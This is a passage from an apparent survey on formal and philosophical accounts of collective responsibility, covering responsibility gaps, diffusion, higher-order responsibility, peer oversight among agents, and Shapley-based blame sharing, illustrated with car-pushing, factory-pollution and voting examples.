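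An account based on prevention can also count bystanders as responsible. Suppose that Dan is strong enough to help push the heavy car but chooses not to, while Adam, Ben and Carl push. To guarantee that the car stays on the road, three of the four men have to hold back, because any two could push it over. Every set of three is therefore a minimal preventing group, and Dan belongs to three of these four sets, even though he held back. Minimality excludes people whose power was not needed but not those who used their power well, so the account needs a further condition to clear Dan.

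### Two gunmen and two pushers

Canavotto compares two cases in which two people kill a man. In the first, both shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. In the second, they push him off a cliff, and neither push alone would have been enough. The table shows the results for each case under deliberative stit and her three operators.

| Kind of responsibility | Each gunman | The two gunmen as a group | Each pusher | The two pushers as a group |
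|---|---|---|---|---|
| deliberatively sees to it | yes | yes | no | yes |
| potential | yes | yes | no | yes |
| strong | no | no | no | yes |
| plain | yes | no | no | yes |

Stit logic treats the two groups alike, but Canavotto's operators for strong and plain actual responsibility distinguish them. The gunmen as a group are not strongly responsible, because the man would have died if only one of them had fired. They are not plainly responsible either, because their joint action included more than was needed to kill him. The pushers' joint action was both necessary and minimally sufficient, so the pair is responsible in every sense.

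Canavotto notes that philosophers can argue that a gunman is more responsible than a pusher, because he ensured the death, or that the pusher is more responsible, because he could have prevented it. She decides between these views with her expected-result condition. A shot is expected to kill and a single push is not, so the pusher's contribution might have been an accident. On her account, a group is responsible only when no member stands out as a substantial contributor. She connects this with the problem of many hands, the difficulty of dividing responsibility among people who produced a result together.

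The verdict on the gunmen is acceptable if group responsibility covers only what no individual is already responsible for, since each gunman is responsible for the whole death. It is less acceptable if group responsibility means that they killed him together, because the verdict is the same whether the two gunmen planned the murder or had never met.

Clearing the individual pushers is harder to defend. Each push was necessary, and each man could have saved the victim by standing still. Whether a push contributed by accident seems to depend on what the pusher knew about the other man, and the operators do not represent knowledge. A pusher who saw the other man braced against the victim's back did not contribute by accident. The pair can be responsible without its members being cleared, as is the case under contributive responsibility.

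Under Canavotto's operators, each pair in the three-pusher case is plainly responsible, no individual is, and the trio is only potentially responsible. She regards the trio's status as an intuitive "medium level" of responsibility. If all three pushes had been necessary, the trio would have been plainly responsible and the pairs would not.

On a prevention account, the verdicts on the two killings are reversed.

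| Smallest groups | Two gunmen | Two pushers |
|---|---|---|
| whose actions were enough | each gunman | the pair |
| that could have prevented the death | the pair | each pusher |

Neither gunman could have saved the victim alone, but together they could have. Whether a group or its individual members are responsible for a death therefore depends on whether responsibility is defined by sufficiency or by prevention, even if the people involved have no connection to each other.

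### What the members have to know

Agentive responsibility adds knowledge to a causal condition, and a group can know something in at least three ways:

- Each member knows it.
- It is common knowledge, which means that each member knows it, each knows that each knows it, and so on without end.
- The members could work it out by pooling what they know, which logicians call distributed knowledge.

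Suppose Adam and Ben push the heavy car after Carl has gone home. If both push, the car will fall, because the road ends at a cliff and someone has removed the barrier. Some of the three conditions can hold without the others, depending on how the men learned these two facts.

| How the men learned the facts | Could they know the danger by pooling? | Does each know it? | Is it common knowledge? |
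|---|---|---|---|
| Adam knows about the cliff and Ben about the barrier | yes | no | no |
| someone told each man both facts in private | yes | yes | no |
| someone told them both facts while they stood together | yes | yes | yes |

For Bulling and Dastani, a coalition knows that it can prevent an outcome if a single joint strategy works in every state that any member considers possible, which means that each member knows the strategy works. The members may still fail to coordinate. Suppose two men can stop a rolling car by both pulling the left rope or both pulling the right one. Each knows that either plan works, so they count as knowing that they can stop the car, but without a signal they may pull different ropes.

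In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) use pooled knowledge and let the people who know differ from the people who can act. Their operator means that one coalition knew how another could have prevented an outcome. They introduce it with the case of Tatiana Tarasoff, whom a student killed in 1969 after telling a therapist he intended to. The therapist's knowledge could have helped others protect her.

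A new member can add to a group's pooled knowledge but never reduce it, so one well-informed bystander can supply knowledge that the people who acted did not have. The other two knowledge conditions become harder to meet as a group grows, because one ignorant member is enough to defeat them. Under either of those conditions, a gang could escape agentive responsibility as a group by recruiting a lookout and telling him nothing. The minimality requirement therefore has to exclude idle members who bring only information if pooled knowledge is the test, or only ignorance if common knowledge is the test.

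*A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* uses common knowledge operators to study collective responsibility and collective guilt at the same three times of choice as their individual counterparts. Common knowledge is of little use at the middle time, on which attribution to single agents depends. If Adam and Ben know nothing about each other's choices and Adam has decided to push, he cannot rule out that Ben is waiting. If Ben were waiting, he could not rule out that Adam was waiting too. Such steps lead to every combination of choices, so the men have common knowledge only of what would happen in all of them, which excludes any avoidable outcome.

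A group version therefore has to use the last time, when all the choices are public. Let *C*◦◦• stand for common knowledge in group *G* at that time, and let *rest* be all the agents outside *G*. The individual notions then carry over naturally:

- The group is knowingly responsible for *p* if *C*◦◦•([*G*]*p* ∧ ¬□*p*). It is common knowledge in the group that its members' choices made an avoidable outcome certain.
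- The group has grounds for guilt over *p* if *C*◦◦•(*p* ∧ ¬[*rest*]*p*) and it is common knowledge that the group should have avoided *p*. The first part means that *p* is true and that the group could have prevented it, given what everyone else did.

When all three men push and then watch the car fall, none of them has grounds for individual guilt, because it would have fallen without his push. Any two of them, or all three, do have grounds for collective guilt, because the members of that group know together that the car would have stayed on the road if they had waited. So a group can have grounds for collective guilt in this sense even when no member has grounds for individual guilt.

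The drawback of using these formulas is that people are judged by information that arrived too late to use. Pooled knowledge avoids this, because each member knows their own choice, so the group's pooled knowledge includes the joint choice even at the middle time. Streit observes in *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT* that the logic of group choice has the same semantics as the logic of distributed knowledge. A group's choice is the overlap of its members' choices, just as its pooled information is the overlap of what they consider possible. But pooled knowledge is a weak basis for blame if the members had no reason to talk to each other. In the first row of the table about the cliff and the barrier, neither man knew of the danger, and it would be odd to say that the two strangers knowingly destroyed the car.

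If two departments of one company were involved instead, and one knew about the cliff and the other about the barrier, people would ask why they had not shared the information. A prior agreement also changes what members can know, since Adam can be confident that Ben will push if they have planned it. The reasonable knowledge condition therefore seems to depend on how the group is organised, but coalitions as such have no organisation.

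### Cohesive groups

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* begins with the question of what separates a shared activity from a mere collection of individual acts. Troquard answers it with a "cohesion network", a diagram of who helps whom within a group. Each point is a smaller group or a single member, and each arrow is a helpful act from one to another. The network must include every member without relying on outsiders or on the whole group acting as a unit.

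He then gives a precise meaning to help. His logic has two basic operators: *E*ᵢ*p* means that agent *i* brings it about that *p*, and *A*ᵢ*p* means that *i* tries to. Agent *i* successfully assists agent *j* with *p* if:

*E*ᵢ(*A*ⱼ*p* → *p*) ∧ *A*ⱼ*p*.

In words, *i* brings it about that *j* will succeed if *j* tries, and *j* does try. Therefore *p* is true, though possibly neither agent brings it about alone. A group cohesively brings about *p* if it has at least one admissible network in which every arrow represents a successful act of assistance.

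Troquard allows only one network for three people lifting a piano, in which each person helps the other two. The group lifts the piano if all three try and each brings it about that, if the other two try, the piano rises. His example of failure comes from the comic strip *Peanuts*, in which Lucy is supposed to hold a football for Charlie Brown to kick. He tries, but she usually pulls the ball away, so she does not bring it about that, if he tries, he succeeds. Charlie Brown does not successfully help her either, so the pair has no working network.

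This logic excludes people for better reasons than that fewer would suffice. Dan fits into no network because he neither tries nor helps. Suppose instead that Adam and Ben each think they are pushing the car to a garage. Their pushes suffice for the fall, so they strictly see to it, but they do not cohesively bring it about, because neither is trying to make the car fall. A group that minimality would reject as too large can also qualify, provided that its extra members help.

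However, the logic does not fully capture organisation. Troquard holds that a group needs a collective goal but need not be collectively aware of it. Two strangers can satisfy the formula by pushing from opposite ends of a long lorry, each hoping to wreck it and neither aware of the other. A system's designer must also decide which networks count for a given purpose, much as Canavotto's modeller must decide which actions oppose which.

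A corporation or a state has more structure than a group that merely acts together. According to *Five elements of group agency* (2023), a group that acts jointly must meet further conditions to be an agent. It must be organised to act flexibly as its goals require. Its members must also go along with the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice", and this must enable the group to make and honour commitments. A demolition firm that sends three employees to wreck a car could meet all of these conditions, while three friends who wreck one together meet few of them.

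### Does a group's responsibility reduce to its members'?

Khoury's *Individual and Collective Responsibility* separates who is responsible from what they are responsible for, either of which can be individual or collective. The philosopher Peter French argued that some things are true only of collectives, such as disbanding or electing a president. These examples show that there are collective acts, but leave open whether a collective agent is responsible for them or only its members are.

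The best argument that group responsibility does not reduce to the responsibility of individual members is that a group can reach a decision that none of its members would reach. Suppose three engineers decide whether a bridge can open by voting separately on its foundations, cables and deck. The bridge opens if a majority approves each part.

| | Are the foundations safe? | Are the cables safe? | Is the deck safe? | Should the bridge open? |
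|---|---|---|---|---|
| first engineer | yes | yes | no | no |
| second engineer | yes | no | yes | no |
| third engineer | no | yes | yes | no |
| committee | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The committee opens the bridge although every engineer thinks it should stay closed. If it collapses, no engineer held the judgement that led to the opening. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, takes the possibility of such decisions as strong evidence that group agents exist over and above their members. He sets out three conditions from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit under which a group agent is morally responsible:

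- it faces a choice between good and bad or right and wrong;
- it has the understanding and evidence needed to judge the options;
- it has the control needed to choose between them.

Piovarchy's example is Volkswagen, which broke emissions laws although it understood the costs and could have complied.

A defender of reduction can reply that the members' votes and the rule for combining them fully explain the committee's decision. Each engineer could have kept the bridge closed by changing one "yes" to "no", so each is passively responsible for the opening, and the three together strictly see to it. If one of them saw the result and kept quiet, that person is to blame for the silence, and whoever adopted the rule may be to blame for the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* also reports an objection based on fairness, that holding groups responsible violates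 principles of individual responsibility. For example, a fine on a company can cost employees who opposed what it did.

The reply deals well with causal responsibility but less well with agentive responsibility. Each engineer voted honestly and thought the bridge unsafe, so it is hard to find a member whose state of mind matches the decision. Khoury also suspects that holding an individual responsible for a collective act makes blame depend on an unacceptable kind of luck. In the car case, Adam's push and state of mind are the same whether or not Ben joins in, but there is a collective act for Adam to answer for only if Ben does.

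List and Pettit's conditions also have a gap. Piovarchy imagines a company whose constitution forbids it to consider environmental harm. The company destroys a forest and could not have decided otherwise, so it lacks the control that the third condition requires. Many people would still blame the company, and Piovarchy argues that they are right because its action reflects an objectionable judgement about which reasons matter. A reductionist would blame the founders who wrote the constitution. A definition based on prevention would support the founders' responsibility, since they had an alternative and the company did not.

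The formal accounts lean towards reduction because of how they are built. In stit, a group's choice is just the combination of its members' choices. Troquard calls his own view reductionist, and his rule against relying on the whole group lets him translate every statement about a group into statements about individuals. A modeller who disagrees might add the committee to the model as a fourth agent, but this conflicts with independence of agency, which would require the committee to be able to open the bridge even if all three engineers rejected every part of it. Letting the committee choose after the votes does not help, because the voting rule then leaves it only one option.

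## Outcomes for which no individual is responsible

When the three engineers open a bridge that each thinks is unsafe, none of them could have guaranteed that it would stay closed, because the other two might have approved every part. So no engineer is counterfactually responsible for the opening. This is a responsibility gap, or responsibility void, in which a bad and avoidable outcome occurs but no individual is responsible for it under the definition in use.

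Philosophers use the phrase "responsibility gap" more widely than researchers who model group decisions formally, who usually ask only whether at least one agent is responsible. Some philosophers apply it to harm caused by an AI system that cannot itself be a moral agent. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes disasters such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, where some individuals are responsible but, on leading theories, their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm.

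### The same deaths under different definitions

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) imagine two factories beside a river, each with 20 kilograms of a pollutant. It takes 15 kilograms to kill the fish, so either factory can kill them alone. The table shows who is responsible for the deaths. In the last column, factory A chooses first and factory B sees A's choice. In the other columns, they choose at the same time.

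| Who dumps | Active | Passive | Contributive | Counterfactual | Counterfactual, A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only A | A | A | A | nobody | nobody |
| only B | B | B | B | nobody | B |
| both | both | nobody | both | nobody | nobody |

Jiang and Naumov use counterfactual responsibility. If the factories choose at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, since the other might dump. All three harmful joint actions are then in the gap. If A chooses first and does not dump, B can save the fish and is responsible if it dumps. But once A has dumped, B cannot save the fish, so the two joint actions in which A dumps remain in the gap.

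In the factory example, passive responsibility leaves a gap only when both factories dump, while active and contributive responsibility leave none. Active responsibility is not always better at avoiding gaps, since nobody is actively responsible when three men push the heavy car.

Naumov holds an agent responsible for an outcome if it is counterfactually responsible or saw to the outcome. Accepting either kind of responsibility leaves fewer outcomes for which no individual is responsible, but some may remain. He considers three factories that have 20, 10 and 10 kilograms of pollutant and choose simultaneously whether to dump it. None can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other two have enough pollutant to kill them, so none can be counterfactually responsible for the deaths. The first factory sees to the deaths if it dumps its pollutant, but if only the other two dump theirs, no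 single factory is responsible.

### Changing the order of choices

Agents who choose later know more, which can give them the power to prevent an outcome. Jiang and Naumov point out that traffic rules use this effect. A "give way" sign determines who decides last, and therefore who is responsible for a crash.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses the example of a salsa team to show that the order of decisions needs care. Ann, Bob and Charles each choose a red, white or blue costume. The judges will disqualify the team unless Ann's costume matches at least one of the men's.

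| Order of choice | Who is counterfactually responsible for a disqualification? |
|---|---|
| all at once | nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

When Ann chooses first, each man can save the team by matching her. When she chooses last, only she can.

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. Jiang and Naumov regard this as a defect, because each agent can blame the others or wait for them to act. If diffusion exists when all agents choose at once, having them choose in sequence cannot remove it, because an agent who could prevent the outcome can still do so in any order. Choosing in sequence may also fail to close a responsibility gap, in which no agent is responsible. In the clemency procedure, whichever of the Board and the Governor decides first can refuse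 without anyone being counterfactually responsible.

### What it costs to avoid gaps and diffusion

A procedure can have diffusion of responsibility for one outcome and a responsibility gap for the opposite outcome. Naumov models the launch of American Minuteman II missiles, which the President can abort or authorise. If the President authorises it, the missiles launch only if two officers turn their keys simultaneously.

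If the missiles launch, all three people are counterfactually responsible, because each could have stopped them. If the missiles don't launch, nobody is counterfactually responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch, since the President needed both officers and each officer needed the other. Naumov treats only the launch as undesirable, so he counts the procedure as free of gaps. Someone who considered failing to launch the bad outcome would find a gap, unless seeing-to-it also counted as responsibility, because a President who aborts or an officer who leaves a key unturned ensures that the missiles stay in place.

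A theorem by Naumov and Tao explains why this procedure has a gap for one of its two results. An agent is a dictator at some point if, from then on, it can force any of the possible decisions, whatever the others do. A procedure is an "elected dictatorship" if every possible course of events includes a point at which some agent is a dictator. The theorem, as Jiang and Naumov report it, is that when everyone knows all the earlier choices, the procedures without gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships. An elected dictatorship has no gaps because the dictator could have forced a different decision and so is responsible for the actual one. In the missile procedure, no agent ever has the power both to force a launch and to prevent it, so the procedure is not an elected dictatorship and must have a gap.

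Avoiding diffusion has a similar drawback. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures in which agents act in turn and know all the earlier moves. They prove that without diffusion, a procedure with two agents has a dictator from the start, and one with more agents must be an elected dictatorship.

| Procedure for passing a law | Dictator from the start | When is more than one party responsible? |
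|---|---|---|
| Articles of Confederation: Congress decides alone | Congress | never |
| US Constitution: the President can veto a bill and Congress can override the veto | Congress | when Congress lets a veto stand |
| most of the colonies: the Assembly, the Governor and the King must all agree | nobody | when a bill becomes law |

When a vetoed bill dies under the Constitution, the President and Congress are both responsible, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. This also shows that having a dictator does not by itself prevent diffusion of responsibility.

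An elected dictatorship need not give anyone control at the start. In one design by Naumov and Tao, an assembly that has passed a bill sends it either to the King for a final decision or to the Governor, who sends it to the King or back to the assembly for a final vote. Whoever decides last is solely responsible, but nobody can guarantee the result at the start.

The theorem about diffusion does not apply to secret ballots. A majority vote by secret ballot among three or more people has neither diffusion nor a dictator, but only because no voter is ever counterfactually responsible for the result.

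### How hard it is to check for gaps

Shi's method can find responsibility gaps in a reasonable time only if the tree of possible moves is small enough to write out. Jiang and Naumov therefore describe the acceptable joint actions with a short formula and study how hard it is to check a procedure for gaps when it is described this way.

A procedure has no gap if, for every harmful joint action, there is an agent with an alternative that would have avoided harm for every choice by later agents. The pattern "for every, there is, for every" places the problem of checking this condition in the complexity class Π₃, and Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is Π₃-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Checking that a procedure has no diffusion is complete for Π₂, which allows one fewer alternation, and so is checking that it has neither gaps nor diffusion. Checking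 for both properties is therefore easier than checking for the absence of gaps alone, unless the two classes are the same.

### When a third agent creates a gap

Shi proves that when two agents take turns, there is never a responsibility gap if seeing-to-it counts alongside counterfactual responsibility. Whenever an avoidable outcome occurs, some agent removed the last chance of avoiding it. If that agent does not count as having seen to the outcome, then at some point it lacked the power to guarantee the outcome. With only two agents, the other could have prevented the outcome at that point, and so is counterfactually responsible.

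The argument fails with three agents, and Barry Beach's case nearly became a counterexample. In December 2014, Montana legislators introduced a bill to let the Governor grant clemency without the Board's support. If the Legislature had rejected the bill and the Board had then denied Beach's petition, nobody would have been responsible, by Shi's definitions, for his staying in prison. The Board would have removed his last chance of release, but it did not have the power from the start to keep him in prison, because the Legislature could have let the Governor bypass it. In fact, the Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor freed Beach that November.

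This gap results from Shi's strict definition of seeing-to-it. Under the simpler definition, in which removing the last chance to avoid the outcome is enough, one of her lemmas implies that every avoidable outcome of a turn-taking procedure has exactly one responsible agent. She objects that the simpler definition would credit a neglectful doctor with a good result. That is much odder than holding the Board responsible for keeping Beach in prison by denying his petition.

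### Being responsible for the gap

Shi's own solution is to ask who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. In the clemency case, the Legislature could have avoided the gap by passing the bill, because the Governor would then have decided alone and been responsible for the result. The Board could also have avoided it by recommending clemency. Both are therefore counterfactually responsible for the gap. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility for the outcome.

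Peer review is an everyday example. If a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer who never reads it, the reviewer is responsible for the missing review. If nobody assigned the paper, the programme chair is second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the lack of a responsible person. If the chair is ill and has no replacement, there may be a second-order gap, in which nobody is responsible for that lack. Third-order responsibility is responsibility for that gap, and so on.

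Suppose three factories, each with 20 kilograms of pollutant, decide in the order A, B, C. Again, 15 kilograms kills the fish.

| What happens | Who is responsible | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| A and B hold back, and C dumps | C | first |
| A holds back and B dumps | B | second |
| A dumps | A | third |

When only C dumps, it could have saved the fish. B cannot guarantee that the fish survive, but if it does not dump, C will be responsible for any deaths. Similarly, by not dumping, A can guarantee that some agent has first- or second-order responsibility for any deaths.

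Shi proves that this process eventually closes the gap for any avoidable outcome. As long as some endings lie inside the gap and others outside, an agent somewhere in the tree has one option that guarantees an ending outside the gap and another that could lead into it. If the procedure ends in the gap through the second option, that agent is responsible for the gap at the next order. Each order therefore removes at least one ending from the gap, so a procedure with *N* possible endings has no gap left by order *N* − 1.

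Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents each act once, no gap remains at order *n*. This bound is much smaller than the previous one, falling from 1,023 to 10 for ten agents with two options each. A lower order may be enough in a particular case, but checking whether order *d* is enough is complete for the class Π<sub>2*d*+1</sub>, so it becomes harder as *d* increases.

They prefer this approach to blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. If A holds back and B and C dump, that group is B and C, who can then blame each other, whereas only B is second-order responsible.

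Higher-order responsibility suits the programme chair, whose job is to make sure that someone is accountable, but it suits the factories less well. When factory A dumps enough poison to kill the fish by itself, the natural complaint is that A killed them, and its failure to leave someone else accountable seems irrelevant. Active responsibility expresses that complaint directly.

### Requiring more than one responsible agent

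Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as a goal. A procedure has "*k*-oversight" if at least *k* agents are counterfactually responsible for every harmful outcome. Each of these agents could have prevented the harm, so it occurs only if all of them fail to do so. With two-oversight, a single faulty or malicious agent cannot cause harm.

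One example has three lakes and six factories. Each factory must dump its waste in one of two lakes, and four factories can reach each lake. The fish in a lake die only if all four use it. The factories act in order, and AI agents choose the lakes.

| Who controls the factories | Agents responsible if fish die |
|---|---|
| one agent controls all six | one |
| three agents control 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6 | two |
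| two agents control 1 to 3 and 4 to 6 | two |

The third agent does not increase the number of agents responsible. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that if some division of the decisions gives *k*-oversight, then some division among only *k* agents does too. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

The algorithm gives each decision point a number, roughly how many separate mistakes it would take to make harm unavoidable. One choice can lower the number by at most 1, and every decision point has an option that does not lower it. If the number is at least *k* at the start, the algorithm assigns all the points numbered 1 to agent 1, those numbered 2 to agent 2, and so on up to *k*. Harm has number 0, so the number must pass through every value from *k* down to 1 before harm occurs. Each agent must therefore have made a choice that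 lowered the number when it could have chosen an option that did not.

This goal conflicts with avoiding diffusion of responsibility. In the case of the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, Naumov suggests letting the driver, instead of the autopilot, decide when to hand over control. The driver would then be solely responsible for a crash after taking over, because the autopilot could no longer guarantee safety by keeping control. This makes blame easier to assign, but it also takes away the autopilot's power to prevent the crash. Someone mainly concerned with preventing harm has reason to prefer oversight.

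The theorem covers only the number of agents, not whether their mistakes are related. Two AI agents built on the same model may fail in the same situations, and two-oversight then gives less protection than it would if their failures were independent.

### Do better definitions leave any gaps?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is, and called this the problem of "no hands". He worried that people could organise themselves to do harm without anyone being held responsible. Braham and van Hees replied that such conclusions were premature, because nobody had done the formal analysis needed to trace each person's part in the outcome.

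Their NESS test gives a different result in the bridge case. Exactly two engineers approved each part, so every "yes" was needed and all three engineers contributed. More generally, the completeness theorem rules out gaps in contributive responsibility when the agents' actions determine what happens. The remaining question is whether the engineers had a reasonable opportunity to act otherwise. Each could have voted "no" on every part, but would then have had to call a part unsafe while believing it was safe.

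In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees accept that gaps are a problem for many voting procedures. They prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can avoid gaps only by allowing responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Naumov illustrates fragmentation with a researcher who wants to hire someone with a background in both ethics and AI. An assistant shortlists only candidates without a background in ethics, and the researcher then picks one who has no background in AI either. The assistant and the researcher are each responsible for one of the missing qualifications.

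Fragmentation differs from diffusion, in which several agents are responsible for the same thing. As Jiang and Naumov explain, a single voter can almost never guarantee a result, so Braham and van Hees, unlike Naumov and Tao, ask whether the person failed to take the most effective action against it.

Mohsen and Naumov describe a related standard called best-effort responsibility. Three people vote in secret on whether to kill a cat, and all vote to kill it. None could have saved it alone, and no single vote made its death certain. But voting to spare it was never worse for the cat and sometimes better, so each voter failed to make the best effort and is responsible. By the same reasoning, the three men who push the heavy car are each responsible, although they are not under the stricter test of De Giacomo and colleagues.

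Under best-effort responsibility, there is still nobody responsible for a bad outcome when everyone acted sensibly. For example, when the salsa dancers choose their costumes at the same time, no colour is better than another, so nobody is responsible for a disqualification. This seems acceptable if the dancers had no chance to talk, but if they did, one could ask why they did not agree on a colour.

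In his work on cooperation, the philosopher Hein Duijf distinguishes competitive decisions from cooperative ones, in which people reason as a team about what they should do together. The dancers are a team, and "we should all wear red" is a plan that would have worked. If they agreed on it and Ann wore blue, she is at fault. If each misunderstood which colour they had agreed on, the team failed to carry out a plan it could easily have followed, but it is hard to find a member who did anything wrong.

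### When no contributor knew

Braham and van Hees assume that people know which outcomes follow from which combinations of actions, and are uncertain only about what others will do. Without this assumption, there can again be outcomes for which no individual is responsible, even though every avoidable outcome has a contributor.

Suppose two factories each dump 10 kilograms of pollutant into a river. Both managers rely on an official handbook that wrongly says the river can safely take 50 kilograms. Just 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish, so they die. Each factory contributed to the deaths, because the fish would have survived either load alone. Whether anyone is agentively responsible depends on what the managers had to know.

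| Knowledge condition | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|
| the agent could not rule out that the fish would die | both |
| the agent knew an action that would keep the fish alive | both |
| the agent had reason to think that the fish would probably die | nobody |
| the agent knew that its dumping would kill the fish | nobody |

The top row is Parker and colleagues' agentive condition, which never reopens a responsibility gap because agents in their model have no false beliefs. The next row corresponds to Naumov and Tao's condition. The managers meet it because each knows that holding back would keep the fish safe, although neither sees any need to hold back. The managers are excused only under the stricter conditions, which leave nobody responsible for the deaths.

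Some of these responsibility gaps are intentional. In 2017, two candidates for an English county council tied and drew straws for the seat. Naumov describes a version in which one candidate holds the straws and the other draws. If the second candidate draws the short straw, his choice guarantees his loss, and drawing the other straw would have prevented it. But he could not tell the straws apart, and Naumov accepts that it would be wrong to hold him responsible for losing. The procedure is fair because neither candidate can knowingly control the result.

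Naumov suggests that designers could also reduce diffusion by withholding information from some agents. A company could misuse this method, for example by telling each department too little to recognise a danger. Pettit's worry about people who organise themselves to escape responsibility would apply again. The managers who withheld the information might have second-order responsibility if sharing it would have ensured that someone was responsible. However, Shi's theorem assumes that every agent sees all the earlier moves, and she leaves open how far her results extend to agents who do not.

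## Chance and degrees of responsibility

Tests for gaps and diffusion count responsible agents, so they treat responsibility as all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern (2004) argue in *Responsibility and Blame* that this is too coarse. Whether Mr. B wins an election 11–0 or 6–5, each of his voters is a cause of his victory, but a voter seems less responsible in the 11–0 win.

### How close an agent was to being decisive

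Chockler and Halpern give a cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent's action decisive. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. They use the 2001 definition of actual cause, which lets us change what other agents did, so a single vote or push can be a cause by itself.

- In the 6–5 election, each winning vote was already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1.
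- In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and the degree is 1/6.
- When Adam, Ben and Carl push the heavy car, Adam's push would be decisive if one of the others had waited, so *k* is 1 and the degree is 1/2.

The three pushers' degrees add up to 3/2. The sum can exceed 1 because each degree measures how far one agent was from being decisive, and several agents can be equally close. In the 6–5 election, all six winning voters were decisive, so their degrees add up to 6. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also suggest using the degree to check whether a system can tolerate faults, since a component with degree 1 has no backup.

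The degree of responsibility can depend on which changes seem reasonable. Suzy's degree for breaking the bottle is 1 if we may suppose that Billy's accurate throw misses. If we rule that out, we must remove Billy's throw instead, and her degree falls to 1/2, even though only her rock hit the bottle.

The degree also doesn't reflect how much each agent did, so Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the actions. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and either load alone would have made it collapse. The unweighted degrees are 1/2 each, and the weighted ones are 0.9 and 0.1. In Chockler and Halpern's version, the porch can hold 999 pounds. They put the unweighted degrees at 1/2 there too, but by their definition both are 1, with or without weights, because removing either load would have saved the porch.

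### Dividing an outcome into shares

A different approach uses the Shapley value to divide the whole outcome among the agents. Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 as a way to share the gains from cooperation. An agent's share is the amount it adds when it joins a coalition, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

In the car case, a coalition is worth 1 if its members' pushes suffice for the fall and 0 otherwise. The second man to join always raises the coalition's worth from 0 to 1.

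| Order of joining | Who makes the coalition sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Adam, Ben, Carl | Ben |
| Adam, Carl, Ben | Carl |
| Ben, Adam, Carl | Adam |
| Ben, Carl, Adam | Carl |
| Carl, Adam, Ben | Adam |
| Carl, Ben, Adam | Ben |

Each man makes the difference in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3. The shares add up to 1 because exactly one man makes the difference in each order. With coalitions valued this way, an agent has a share above zero exactly when it is contributively responsible.

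For *n* agents, the share of agent *i* is the sum, over every coalition *J* that does not contain *i*, of

|*J*|! (*n* − |*J*| − 1)!/*n*! × (value of *J* with *i* − value of *J*).

The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *J* join before *i*.

The two measures can rank the same cases differently.

| Case | Degree of each cause | Sum of the degrees | Shapley share of each cause |
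|---|---|---|---|
| a 1–0 vote | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a 100–99 vote | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |
| an 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| three men push and two are enough | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
| lightning and a match start a fire, and either is enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| lightning and a match start a fire, and both are needed | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

Chockler and Halpern see the first two rows as a weakness of their degree of responsibility, because a voter in the larger election can say that 99 others also chose the winner. They mention work on a definition based on the Shapley value that would separate these cases. But Shapley shares do not distinguish the two fires. Halpern points out that the lightning and the match are causes of both fires, but that their degrees of responsibility differ between the two.

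The degree is therefore useful for judging whether Adam could easily have been in a position to save the car, and the Shapley share for deciding how much of the loss to attribute to him if the total is fixed.

Courts do not always divide a loss this way. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, if Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, reply that penalties reflect considerations besides blame, and that shares of blame still matter when Suzy tries to recover some of the money from Billy.

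### Dividing a group's blame

If each person's blame is measured by how much their action raised the chance of harm, everyone in a group can be almost blameless even though the group is clearly to blame. For example, a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each overfishes and expects ten others to do so too, so he thinks his own overfishing barely raises the chance that the fish will die out. Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to solve this problem.

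They therefore first apply the same measure to groups, again reducing blame when the alternatives are demanding. A group's alternatives are coordinated efforts instead of single actions. If the fishermen could easily have set up fines for overfishing, the group is very blameworthy. If no two of them speak the same language, its blame is close to 0.

The next step is to divide the blame of the whole group among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms:

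- Efficiency: the members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the agents does not change their shares.
- Strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first situation.

Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

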